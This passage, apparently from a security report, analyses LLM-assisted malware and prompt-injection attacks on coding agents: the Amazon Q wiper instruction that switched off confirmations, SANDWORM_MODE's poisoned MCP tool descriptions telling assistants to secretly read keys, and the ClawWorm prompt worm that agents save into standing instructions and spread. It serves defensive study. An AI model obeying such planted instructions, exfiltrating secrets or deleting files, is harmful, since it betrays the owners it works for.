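Hortea and colleagues did not test their programs against any antivirus product. An earlier study did, with less impressive results for the attacker. *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, July 2025) used Codestral, an open-weight model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite the source code of ten existing pieces of Windows malware one function at a time. The researchers submitted the resulting 618 variants to VirusTotal and recorded what share of its antivirus engines raised an alarm.

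For the simplest sample, a virus of 230 lines, the average share of engines that detected it fell from 72% to 41%. For several larger samples, the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which the study gives as the typical result. For three others, including the ransomware families Conti and Babuk, it hardly changed. Even after a typical reduction, most engines still detected the malware. For example, detection of Dexter, which attacks shop payment terminals, fell from 83% to 72%.

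A variant that fewer engines detect is no use to an attacker if it has stopped working. The researchers therefore took the variants that had become harder to detect on VirusTotal and compared the sequence of requests each one made to Windows with that of the original. For a ransomware sample called RedPetya, 86% of these variants still behaved like the original, but for Conti only about 20% did.

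The process also needed a person to fix the model's code so that it would compile. This took one of the researchers 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant. That is little work for a skilled programmer, but malware that rewrote itself on a victim's machine would have nobody to do it.

Some disguises made a virus easier to detect. On a second scanning service, about 27% of engines detected the simplest virus in its original form, but 41% detected it after the model had deliberately obscured two of its functions. The researchers suspect that the scanners recognised a well-known trick for resisting analysis that the model had added.

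Results were just as uneven against Malgraph, a machine-learning detector. *LLMalMorph* reports a success rate of up to 91%, which comes from applying one style of rewriting to Babuk. The team tried six styles on each of the four samples that Malgraph could detect before rewriting. In 15 of those 24 combinations, no variant evaded detection.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Akil and colleagues used an older and much smaller model, and they altered only some of the functions in malware that antivirus companies already knew. Claude wrote its programs from scratch, so a scanner would have had no old code to recognise. But a large structural distance doesn't show how many scanners a program would evade, because a signature will still match if the changes miss the part it covers.

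### Models small enough to hide inside malware

Malware that carried its own model would need no connection or key, but the model would have to be small. Hortea and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the searching part alone.

The five models below 500 million parameters never produced a working version. One with 500 million succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. It would add about three gigabytes to the malware at two bytes per parameter.

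By the study's measures, the largest model's output was more varied than Claude's, with an average structural distance of 0.45 and an average embedding distance of 0.42. The researchers attribute this to errors, such as stray sentences in the code and unclosed blocks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that they measured the 126 working programs, because Lua refuses to run a script with an unclosed block. Some failed attempts may have been included in the comparison, but either way, a high score on these measures is not a sign of skill.

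The 5.1% figure looks less reliable after a follow-up from October 2026. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in the same size range on two tasks, listing a folder's contents and creating a backdoor, in both Lua and Python. The study is the closest thing to a replication, although the same four researchers wrote it and it measures how often the code works, not how much it varies.

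The follow-up mostly reports the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a 5.1% success rate on each corresponds to

1 − (1 − 0.051)⁵ ≈ 0.23

or about 23% over five attempts. On the folder task in Lua, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how the researchers put the task to it. On the backdoor task in Lua, it ranged from 0% to 99%. A single success rate for a small model may therefore reflect the wording of the test as much as the ability of the model.

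The minimum model size needed for success also fell. SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, had failed every attempt in the first study. In the follow-up, it completed the folder task in Python within five attempts about 54% of the time, but it never succeeded in Lua when the researchers used the basic version of the task. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still failed at everything.

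Even so, the researchers concluded that models of this size were not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten code and needed too much computing power for widespread use in malware. The tests ran on a server with a specialised graphics processor, which few victims' computers would have. The backdoor task was generally the harder of the two, but both were much smaller than the four-part program that Claude wrote, so a model that can list a folder may still be far from able to rewrite the malware that carries it.

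## The file-deleting instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Malware can use an AI agent already installed on the victim's machine instead of carrying its own model. In July 2025, someone added code designed to do this to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which puts Amazon's AI coding assistant inside Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Amazon released the altered extension to customers without noticing. The code tried to start a second Amazon agent on the customer's machine and have it delete the customer's files and cloud resources. It failed, and Amazon says no customer lost data.

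This was a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they already trust and install.

### How an outsider changed the extension

Amazon develops the extension in a public repository, a shared store of code, on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, but only accounts with write access can change the code itself. The outsider got write access through CodeBuild, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that builds and tests software automatically.

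AWS's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025) explains the weakness. If a project is set to build every pull request automatically, CodeBuild runs strangers' code before anyone has read it. That code can search the build machine's memory for the access token, a kind of password that gives CodeBuild access to the repository. The token for Amazon's extension allowed writing as well as reading. AWS's main bulletin on the incident, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), calls the token "inappropriately scoped".

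That token let the outsider change the code without anyone's approval. Some early accounts missed this. The security company Koi, for example, wrote that Amazon had merged a malicious pull request, and asked how it got past the reviewers. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the person claiming responsibility described submitting a pull request and then receiving "admin credentials on a silver platter". This account fits the use of a stolen token better than a mistake by a reviewer.

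Nobody outside Amazon has found the pull request that extracted the token. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, searched a public archive of GitHub activity from June, when the claimant said the extraction happened, and found no contact between the claimant's account and the repository. The claimant may have used another account. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* explains that attackers can also hide such a step by adding malicious code to a harmless-looking pull request and erasing it once the automatic build has run.

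Researchers at the security company Wiz later found a related flaw in four other Amazon repositories before any known attacker did. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the flaw could have let in unwanted code. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, AWS has since added an option that makes a stranger's pull request wait for approval before CodeBuild builds it.

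### Six days in July

In Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Bargury used the same archive to date the attack to the minute. The table combines his times with those in AWS's bulletin, all converted to UTC.

| Time in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The outsider puts the deletion instruction in a backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The outsider alters the script that packages the extension |
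| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, with the added code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removes the change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0, without the added code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media publishes the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin |

The outsider split the attack into two parts to make it harder to notice. The instruction was in a backup file, apart from the main code, and the altered script fetched that file and replaced one of the extension's normal files with it. The script made this swap only when building the version for customers, so Amazon's tests ran on the harmless original. The change to the script also had the same description as a change from another account.

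Version 1.84.0 was therefore the current version for about 31 and a half hours, though published accounts give other figures. CyberInsider has the right dates but says at least 48 hours. Koi says five days, counting from when the code entered the repository, before any customer could install it. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) dates the fix to 24 July, five days too late. AWS's bulletin mentions the fix without dating it, which may explain the mistake.

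It is less clear how Amazon found out. AWS says it discovered the attack through its own investigation, after researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness in CodeBuild. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, thought Amazon had acted only because a reporter asked questions. The GitHub records show that Amazon removed the change more than four days before the story appeared, but not what prompted the removal. Three people reviewed the removal, which Bargury found unusual for this repository, so someone at Amazon probably knew it was important.

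AWS did not notify customers until almost five days after the fix, and about 11 hours after 404 Media's story. The Information pointed out in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers straight away. AWS did not explain the delay on the record.

### An order in the owner's name

When a customer opened Visual Studio Code, the altered extension tried to start Amazon Q's command-line agent, a separate program that AWS renamed the Kiro CLI that November. The added code turned off the agent's confirmations, so the agent would not have asked before using a tool. The instruction was to delete the customer's own files first, then look for AWS accounts that the machine could log in to and delete their servers, stored data and user accounts. The attacker left the details to the agent, which could consult Amazon's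 documentation if it got stuck.

The extension passed its text to the agent as the opening request, where the owner's own words normally go, whereas an attack through a web page or a document, such as the hidden line in an invoice, reaches the model as the result of a tool call. Nothing in the agent's context would have shown that the owner had not written the request. Even a model that ranks the user's instructions above everything it reads in files would have had no reason to refuse it because of its source.

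Amazon's agent might have refused on other grounds. A developer can train a model to question any request to wipe a whole computer, whoever makes it. How the agent would have responded is unknown because the order never reached it.

The same product also had a more familiar weakness, which AWS acknowledged in October 2025 in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). Text in a malicious file could make the assistant run commands, but only if the user had a chat open and the assistant accessed that file. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found similar weaknesses that year in coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google. In the July attack, the customer only had to open the editor. Confirmations and limited permissions can help against both kinds of attack, but in the July attack the attacker's code could switch the confirmations off.

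### Two explanations for the failure

AWS's explanation changed over three days. The first version of its bulletin, preserved at thenote.app, said only that someone had "attempted" a change and that no end users were affected. A later version, described in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, said the code was improperly formatted and would not have worked. The final version, from 25 July, acknowledges that Amazon distributed the malicious code to customers, but says a syntax error (a mistake in the code's grammar) stopped it from doing anything.

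404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the person claiming responsibility wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater." The person said they could have done far more damage but made the wiper defective on purpose, supposedly to test whether Amazon would admit to its poor security.

These explanations are compatible, since a deliberate syntax error is an easy way to disarm a program. The Stack thought the error was probably intentional, and the care taken over the rest of the attack somewhat supports that view. But careful programmers also make syntax errors, and the attacker had good reason to call the wiper harmless. In either case, Amazon's own checks did not stop it.

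There was also some confusion about whether the code ran at all. AWS says it did not execute successfully, while Toulas mentions reports that it did execute but caused no harm. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, shows how both can be right. The added code ran whenever the extension started, and the error then blocked its call to the command-line agent. (The entry rests on information from Amazon, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

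Quinn objected that Amazon could not know that no customer had lost anything, because the agent would have recorded its deletions on the customers' own computers, where Amazon couldn't look. But he wrote this before AWS had mentioned a syntax error. If the error always blocked the call, AWS could establish from the code alone that the agent never received the instruction, provided it read the code correctly.

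### What the installation figure shows

Many reports say the extension had been installed nearly a million times. SC Media counts more than 964,000 installations in total since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. That total doesn't show how many people had version 1.84.0, though *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions speculation that a working instruction could have put a million developers at risk.

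Many people could still have received version 1.84.0. Visual Studio Code updates extensions in the background, so existing users did not have to do anything to get it. CyberInsider says thousands of people downloaded it but cites no source, and AWS's bulletin gives no number.

Even without the syntax error, the attack would have worked only on customers who opened the editor while they had version 1.84.0 and who also had the command-line agent installed and ready to use. Deleting cloud resources would also have required a saved AWS login with permission to delete them. The real exposure could therefore have been far below the 964,000 installations and still serious. To illustrate with invented shares, if a tenth of those installations received version 1.84.0, and a tenth of those were on machines with a working agent, about 9,600 machines would have been exposed.

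The risk would have continued after AWS released version 1.85.0, because anyone who had turned off automatic updates could have kept the old version for weeks. AWS told customers to remove every copy of the old version, including modified versions that other developers had built from the same code.

### QUIETVAULT

Attackers have also used victims' AI tools in real operations. The example on Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 list is QUIETVAULT, which steals credentials from programmers.

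QUIETVAULT is written in JavaScript and first looks for tokens that give access to the victim's GitHub and npm accounts. Programmers use npm to share JavaScript packages, so a thief with a suitable npm token can publish altered versions of the victim's packages and begin another supply-chain attack.

The malware then checks for AI command-line tools on the machine and prompts them to search for other secrets. It sends everything it collects to GitHub. It puts the tokens in a new public repository, where anyone can read them, so people other than the original thief may also use them.

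Google did not name the AI tools, say how many victims there were, or report how often the AI search found something the rest of the malware missed. The case shows that attackers give orders to their victims' agents, but not how much they gain by it.

### Why an attacker would use the victim's agent

In both cases the attacker already had code running on the victim's machine, so they did not need the agent to get in. The altered extension could have deleted the customer's files itself. A few lines of ordinary code can wipe a home directory, and they are more predictable than a language model. The worm SANDWORM_MODE poses the same threat. Matt Moore, of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait". He considered the leaked token the important failure. The token also gave write access to other AWS programming tools, according to Bargury's blog,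 mbgsec (2025).

An agent is more useful to an attacker who doesn't know what is on the machine. An ordinary program can check the places where passwords are usually stored, but it may miss one that somebody pasted into meeting minutes. A language model can read the minutes and recognise the password. Similarly, an agent following the cloud part of the Amazon instruction could have found out which accounts and resources existed and adjusted its commands accordingly.

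An attacker who uses the victim's agent also doesn't need an API key like the one that made PROMPTFLUX easy to cut off, and the victim pays for the requests. If the AI company closed the account behind a QUIETVAULT search, it would cut off the victim, who is its customer. The company could still train its model to refuse such searches, or look for the same prompt arriving from many customers at once.

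Using the agent may also make the attack somewhat harder to detect. As with PROMPTSTEAL, a scanner can find the request in the file but not the commands that the model will produce. Coding agents also routinely open files and run commands, so a search for passwords may not stand out. But sending the results to a new public repository is more conspicuous.

The drawback is that the attacker depends on someone else's software. Many victims have no agent, and others have one that can't open the files the attacker wants. The model may refuse, stop halfway or return the wrong files. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes launching an agent as a loss of control for the attacker, because the agent chooses how to reach the goal. QUIETVAULT limits that risk by stealing the GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code, so the attacker still has those if the AI search fails.

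## SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that plants instructions in AI assistants

SANDWORM_MODE is a worm that steals credentials from programmers who use npm. Like QUIETVAULT, it tries to use the victim's own AI tools to steal, and like PROMPTFLUX, it contains an engine for rewriting its code with a language model. The security company Socket disclosed it on 20 February 2026, according to an advisory from Hive Pro. The samples analysts examined had the rewriting engine disabled, but the attack on AI assistants was active.

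### Two stages of theft

The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that Socket found at least 19 malicious packages on npm from two publisher accounts. Many relied on typing mistakes, such as a programmer installing suport-color instead of the popular package supports-color. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Raj (2026) matched 11 of the 19 to a specific well-known name, and three of those packages imitated Claude or Claude Code. The others had useful-sounding names that copied no particular package.

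The malware works in two stages. The first quickly collects npm and GitHub tokens, other passwords and cryptocurrency keys. It sends the cryptocurrency keys to the attackers immediately, before anything else can expose the malware.

The second stage spreads the worm and attacks the victim's AI assistants. On a programmer's computer, it stays encrypted for two to four days. Sandboxes usually run a suspicious package for a few minutes at most, so they would record the first theft but miss the second stage. On servers that build software automatically, the second stage starts at once, according to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026). Many of those servers exist only for the length of one job, so a delayed second stage would never run on them.

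The worm spreads through npm by using a stolen token to list the packages the victim maintains. Starting with the most downloaded, it adds itself to each package and publishes a minor update. Many projects accept minor updates automatically, so their programmers could receive the worm without mistyping a package name. The settings quoted in SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* limit it to 100 packages per victim, with a pause of 30 seconds to five minutes after each.

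If the worm has a GitHub token, it instead adds a malicious package to the list of software that the victim's projects need. It also alters a template used by Git, the program most programmers use to track changes to code. Git copies this template into every new project on the machine, including a script that adds the malicious package again if somebody has removed it.

Most of this resembles Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. The attack on AI assistants was new. Socket could not tell whether the same people were behind both worms.

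### A false set of tools

The second stage writes a small MCP server, a program that can offer tools to an AI agent, into a hidden folder and gives it a name that sounds like an ordinary programming utility. The worm then looks for the settings files of five assistants (Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf) and adds its server to the list of tool providers in each one it finds. When the owner next starts the assistant, the false tools appear alongside the real ones.

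As SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* explains, the three tools' names suggest that they index a project, check its code for mistakes and scan the packages it depends on, all of which a programmer might well want. But the worm's author added the same hidden text to all three descriptions. It tells the assistant that before using the tool, it must read the victim's npm tokens, Amazon cloud credentials, password files and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The assistant must then pass everything it finds to the tool without telling the user.

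A tool description can work as an instruction because its purpose is largely to instruct the model. The model needs a description of each tool to use it, so the harness puts these descriptions into the context before the work begins. Suppose the small firm's agent, which adds up invoices, has a tool for converting currencies. A legitimate description might include an instruction to find the date on the invoice first and pass it along with the amount, because exchange rates change. The owner never asked for this, but the model should do it, or the total will be wrong.

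The worm's descriptions have the same form. They present reading the victim's keys as a preparatory step and specify where to put the keys in the tool call. Raj suspects that an assistant is more likely to comply when asked for particular files than when asked vaguely for secrets. To refuse, the assistant would have to detect that a code-checking tool doesn't need cloud account keys.

A model may have learned to give little weight to instructions in text that a tool returns, such as the hidden line in an invoice. The tool descriptions, however, are in the context before the model calls any tool, and they come from a provider that the owner has apparently chosen, though in this case the worm chose it. Few owners read these descriptions, since the assistant's window normally shows only the results.

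An assistant that followed the text would do its visible job correctly while stealing in the background, which is the first degree of losing control. Uninstalling the npm package wouldn't end the attacker's control, because the false server stays in the assistant's settings and the same descriptions would return in every new session. Socket therefore advised victims to check those settings as well as delete the packages.

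It is unknown whether any assistant obeyed the instructions. Raj, SafeDep and CrowdStrike describe the attack, but none reports testing it on an assistant. Some assistants would probably refuse. Others might ask the owner's permission before opening a key file, and the request would look odd to anyone who read it carefully.

### The collected secrets stayed on the disk

Even if an assistant followed the planted instructions, the attackers might not have received anything. Raj found that the false server only saves what it receives in a file on the victim's computer. It has no code for sending the file anywhere, and Raj found no code elsewhere in either stage that reads the file.

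SC Media, however, says the worm later sends these secrets out with everything else it has stolen, and CrowdStrike says the assistant sends them out. Raj's finding is more specific and comes from tracing the code, so it is more reliable for these samples. The worm's author may not have finished this part, or may have planned to fetch the file with a later program.

Victims would still have had good reason to replace their keys. According to Raj, the module that sends out the rest of the stolen data also has a place for Amazon credentials and SSH keys, so the worm may not have needed the assistant to get them. Ordinary code in the same part of the worm also collects API keys for nine language-model providers. A thief can use them to run a model at someone else's expense, as APT28 probably did with stolen tokens in PROMPTSTEAL.

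### The rewriting engine was off

The worm's settings include a section for rewriting its own code. DeepSeek Coder, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, would do the rewriting on the victim's machine through Ollama, a popular program for running such models locally.

The settings list four kinds of change. In the harmless program that adds up a list of numbers, the first would rename the running total. The second would restructure the code, perhaps by reading the list from right to left. The third would add a decoy, such as a step that calculates an average nobody uses. The fourth would encode any readable text, so the word "total" might appear only as a row of numbers. The program would give the same answer after all four changes.

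Press reports disagree about whether the engine was running. SecurityWeek wrote that the malware "calls a local Ollama instance" to make these changes, which suggests the engine was running. The Hacker News and SC Media, both drawing on Socket's research, reported that it was off in the packages found so far.

The code supports the second version. SafeDep published the settings, in which the engine is explicitly disabled, and Raj independently found it disabled in the samples Endor Labs analysed. SafeDep also lists ten settings that someone could change from outside the program, including SANDWORM_MODE, which switches between live use and simulation and gave the worm its name. None of the ten enables the engine, so the attackers would have had to release a new version to use it.

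Socket said that the switches disabled rewriting "in some builds", so it may have been on in others. But neither Socket, as quoted in the press, nor the two independent analyses describe a build with rewriting on.

By using a model on the victim's machine, the worm would have avoided the API key and outside connection that PROMPTFLUX needed. The model's developer also couldn't retrain a copy the victim had already downloaded.

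The drawback is that the worm would depend on what was already installed on the victim's machine. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 13 gigabytes, far too much to hide in an npm package, and even a heavily compressed copy would take up more than three. SafeDep describes a setting for calling the model but no code for installing it, so the engine presumably worked only on machines that already had both Ollama and this particular model. Programmers are more likely than most people to have them, but many don't.

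### Whether the model could have done the job

No published test quite matches the task. Hortea and colleagues tested small models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters and produced working code in 5.1% of attempts. DeepSeek Coder is about four and a half times that size, so it would probably have done better on the same test, but its size alone isn't enough to predict how much better.

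Hortea's team also tested a different skill, asking for a new program in Lua, whereas SANDWORM_MODE's engine would have had to alter an existing one in JavaScript. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Code Mutation* (2024) treats generating and altering code as distinct abilities and describes training a lightweight model specifically to alter code.

Rewriting is easier in that the model starts with working code and needn't invent anything to rename a variable, but harder in that it has to keep every part of a long program consistent. The disguised payload in one of the packages was 167 kilobytes, so the model would probably have had to work through it in pieces. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Code Mutation* recommends this approach because a single subroutine is much more manageable than a whole program. But if the model renames something in one piece and misses it in another, the program breaks.

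Such mistakes are hard to notice in JavaScript because an undefined name generally causes an error only when the line that uses it runs. A damaged copy could therefore start normally and fail later. Much of SANDWORM_MODE's code doesn't run until at least two days after installation, so a quick test of each new version would miss errors in that code.

The *LLMalMorph* experiment came closer to the task, since its model rewrote existing malware one function at a time. That model was more than three times the size of DeepSeek Coder, and a person still had to repair its output. No one has tested whether DeepSeek Coder could make all four changes to a program of this length without help, or whether the result would evade any scanners.

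It is also unclear what the attackers would have gained by using a model to disguise the code. Ordinary programs for disguising JavaScript already rename variables, restructure code, add decoys and encode text, and they rarely break anything because they follow fixed rules. A model might produce less predictable changes, but the attackers had already hidden the payload under several layers of encoding and encryption without one.

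### A switch that destroys the victim's files

SANDWORM_MODE also contains a routine that wipes the victim's home directory, which holds the user's documents and settings. The routine runs if the worm can neither spread nor send out stolen data, which The Hacker News describes as losing access to GitHub and npm.

On Linux, the routine would overwrite every file the user can change and then delete it, which makes recovery very difficult. The Windows command that SafeDep quotes overwrites only the free space on a disk, so it would stop anyone from recovering files that had already been deleted but leave existing ones intact. Unless another part of the malware deleted the files first, the Windows version would not have done what its author seems to have intended.

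The trigger makes a sensible response dangerous. A company that discovers the worm will want to cancel the stolen tokens and block the attackers' server, but if the switch were on, that could start the wipe on every machine that still had the worm. Disconnecting an infected computer from the network might also start it. Raj suggests the attackers may have wanted the routine as a deterrent or as leverage.

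This switch was also off in every sample Raj analysed and in the one whose settings SafeDep published. Five months later, CrowdStrike wrote that the switch "activates" when both functions fail, but didn't mention that it was disabled.

### Working code and unknown victims

The table shows which functions were enabled in the analysed samples and which were not. An enabled function may still never have succeeded against anyone.

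| Function | In the analysed samples | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing tokens and cryptocurrency keys | On | How many people lost them |
| Spreading through stolen accounts | On | Whether it infected anyone else's packages |
| Registering false tools with AI assistants | On | Whether any assistant followed the descriptions |
| Sending out what the assistant collects | Raj found no code for it | Whether another program would have done it |
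| Rewriting its own code | Off | Whether the model was capable of it |
| Wiping the home directory | Off | Whether the attackers planned to use it |

The attackers seem to have released the worm before it was ready. SafeDep first tried to analyse yarsg, an imitation of the popular package yargs, but the malware was missing. The package tried to load two files that its author had apparently forgotten to include. Socket also found a related component for automated builds on GitHub, dated 17 February, with comments that openly explained its malicious purpose. Socket thought the attackers might not have meant to publish it yet.

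Raj nevertheless calls SANDWORM_MODE an operational campaign rather than a proof of concept. That is fair in that the packages were on a public registry and contained live code for stealing from anyone who installed them, but this doesn't show how many people installed them.

None of these accounts gives a number of victims, and download counts would be a poor substitute. Tenable's *Download pumping* found that new packages can show unusually high counts within hours, especially when their publishers upload many versions, and that attackers inflate the counts to make a package look popular.

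The list of packages is better evidence of how far the worm spread. If it had spread as designed, infected updates should have appeared under its victims' names, but all 19 packages came from the attackers' own two accounts. Endor Labs' scanner flagged packages within two to five minutes of publication, and by the afternoon of 23 February all of them seemed to be gone from npm. The worm may therefore have spread very little, although anyone who installed a package before it was removed could still have lost their keys.

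SANDWORM_MODE also put stolen data in private GitHub repositories, which outsiders can't see. A related worm used public ones, which researchers could count. When it hit the AntV family of charting packages in May 2026, more than 2,500 repositories carried its marker, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). The security company StepSecurity called this a lower bound on the number of compromised environments. But it also said the attackers had used each stolen token to create at least one repository, so if some tokens created several, there could be fewer victims than repositories. However, the worm used these repositories only when its main route for sending data failed, so many victims may not appear in the count.

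### Miasma and other worms that start from an assistant's settings

The AntV attack was part of a series called Mini Shai-Hulud. Earlier that May, the worm had compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. It released the infected versions through the project's own release system, so they carried valid proof of their origin. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the worm could also plant hooks, which are commands a program runs automatically at set moments, in Claude Code and Visual Studio Code. These hooks ran the data-stealing program again whenever the victim opened either application.

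Miasma, a worm from the same family, hit 32 Red Hat packages in its first wave on 1 June, according to StepSecurity. On 3 June it compromised another 57 packages in under two hours. It also bypassed npm that day and wrote directly to projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that its files were in 123 repositories there.

In each of these projects, the worm added the malware and several small files to start it. The files were for different tools, so the malware could start no matter which of those tools the victim used. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a hook ran it at the start of a session. Visual Studio Code could run it as soon as someone opened the folder, with no AI involved. For Cursor, the worm added a standing instruction to run the malware file as a required part of project setup. In the project SafeDep examined most closely, the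 worm had also changed the command that runs the project's tests.

Only the Cursor file relied on deceiving a model. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the harness ran the hook as it would have run a legitimate one, without any decision by the model. Training a model to resist prompt injection would therefore not stop the other two attacks. Owners have to decide whether to trust a project's settings before the agent loads them.

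Downloading one of these projects was harmless, but just opening it could start the worm. Programmers have long considered it safe to look at someone else's code, and they often do so before deciding whether to use it.

The evidence of spread is also much better for Miasma than for SANDWORM_MODE. Miasma altered five of one maintainer's projects within 49 seconds, which suggests an automated script using a stolen token. In an official Microsoft Azure project, the attackers used a real contributor's token and dated the change to 2020 to make it look old. SafeDep considers the count of 123 projects a minimum, because GitHub's search doesn't cover everything, but the count doesn't measure how many people opened one of those projects.

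According to SafeDep, the worm's file differed between victims because the attackers encrypted the malware with new keys and changed a simple letter-shifting cipher around it. Encrypted viruses of the DOS era used much the same method, and SafeDep's account of it involves no language model. The small files that started the malware stayed the same, and SafeDep found the infected projects by searching for those files.

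Later worms may not come from the same people. According to Tenable's *What the miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model*, someone has published the complete set of tools, so anyone can now launch a similar attack. Tenable also traces Miasma to a developer's password that had been in a collection of stolen credentials for seven weeks before anyone used it. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes another worm that JFrog caught in the wild the same week. It also steals programmers' credentials and uses them to add itself to their projects.

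Attackers have continued to use assistants' settings. In late October, dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) reported a worm in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. The worm starts through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or Visual Studio Code. The site labels the article as AI-assisted, so its figures are less reliable than SafeDep's for Miasma.

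## ClawWorm and attacks that rewrite an agent's settings and memory

SANDWORM_MODE and Miasma used ordinary code to alter the settings of AI assistants. ClawWorm, which researchers built in March 2026, gets the agent to change its own settings. The worm is text that prompts an agent to copy it into the agent's standing instructions and pass it on to other agents. In the latest version of the study, where the researchers call it AgentWorm, the worm completed every stage of its cycle in 63% of 2,250 laboratory trials.

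### How planted text reaches later sessions

The researchers attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat services. It can run commands, edit files and take part in group conversations. The researchers report more than 40,000 active installations.

OpenClaw keeps its settings and memory in plain text files. According to *ASTELD* (2026), one file sets the agent's personality and rules of behaviour, and another holds what it has learned. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes the start of a session with a short equation:

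C₀ = W ∥ u

Here C₀ is the context the model receives first, u is the owner's request, W is the text of the saved files, and ∥ joins u and W end to end. The owner types only u, but W accompanies every request, so if an attacker alters W, the model receives the altered text each time until somebody removes it.

The agent can also write to W, so it can save an attacker's text as well as its owner's preferences. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes two-phase attacks that plant hostile text in one session and trigger the harmful action in another. An owner who looked only at the second session's messages might find nothing wrong.

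### The infection cycle

Suppose the small firm's invoice agent joins a group chat with a supplier's agent that already carries the worm. The supplier's agent welcomes it and recommends adding a few lines to its standing instructions, as if this were routine setup. If the invoice agent agrees, it saves the lines without either owner having to click on anything. These lines are orders to carry out some action every time it starts and to give the same advice to other agents in shared conversations.

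Once the text is in the file, OpenClaw loads it into the system prompt, which gives the text a more trusted role. Li and colleagues described this kind of promotion.

ClawWorm could also arrive through a web page or a skill, an add-on package of instructions and tools that owners install from a public marketplace. If the target agent hesitated, the infected agent could answer its questions for up to eight turns. The infected agent could make up to three attempts in all, each worded differently.

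### Results at each stage

The researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one machine. Each agent had its own files, and the agents were linked only by a simulated chat channel. The researchers scripted the first infection, then let the agents act on their own. They paired each of the three routes with each of three payloads. One payload collected information about the computer, one wasted its resources, and one fetched further instructions from an attacker's server. They tested each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models.

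A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, carried out the action after a restart, and included the worm's text in its reply to a harmless message. The table shows the share of all trials that succeeded at each stage.

| Model | Saved the text | Acted after a restart | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
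| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

GLM-5 refused to save the text in about a third of trials, but nearly always acted on the text after saving it. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text about as often but blocked some of the commands at the restart. Some agents passed the worm on without carrying out its action, so an owner who watched only for suspicious commands would miss those agents.

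Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82% across the five models, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Models that tended to reject messages from another agent were much less likely to reject a skill that the owner had apparently chosen.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker, though less than one might expect. On GLM-5 the first attempt alone completed the cycle in 48% of trials. If each attempt had been an independent draw with at least that chance of getting the text saved, three attempts would have got it saved in at least

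1 − (1 − 0.48)³ ≈ 0.86

or 86% of trials. The actual figure was 64%, so a GLM-5 agent that had refused once tended to refuse again.

"Passed on" in the table means only that the agent produced the worm's text, and another agent might have ignored it. The researchers tested real chains separately, 90 of them, each up to five hops long. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 hops and those through web pages 4.1, because every agent received the same package or link. Direct messages averaged only 3.0. Each agent had to write the message out again, and after several rewrites a coordinator's order could turn into a colleague's suggestion. (Other researchers have studied instructions that spread by persuasion alone.)

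### Estimating an outbreak

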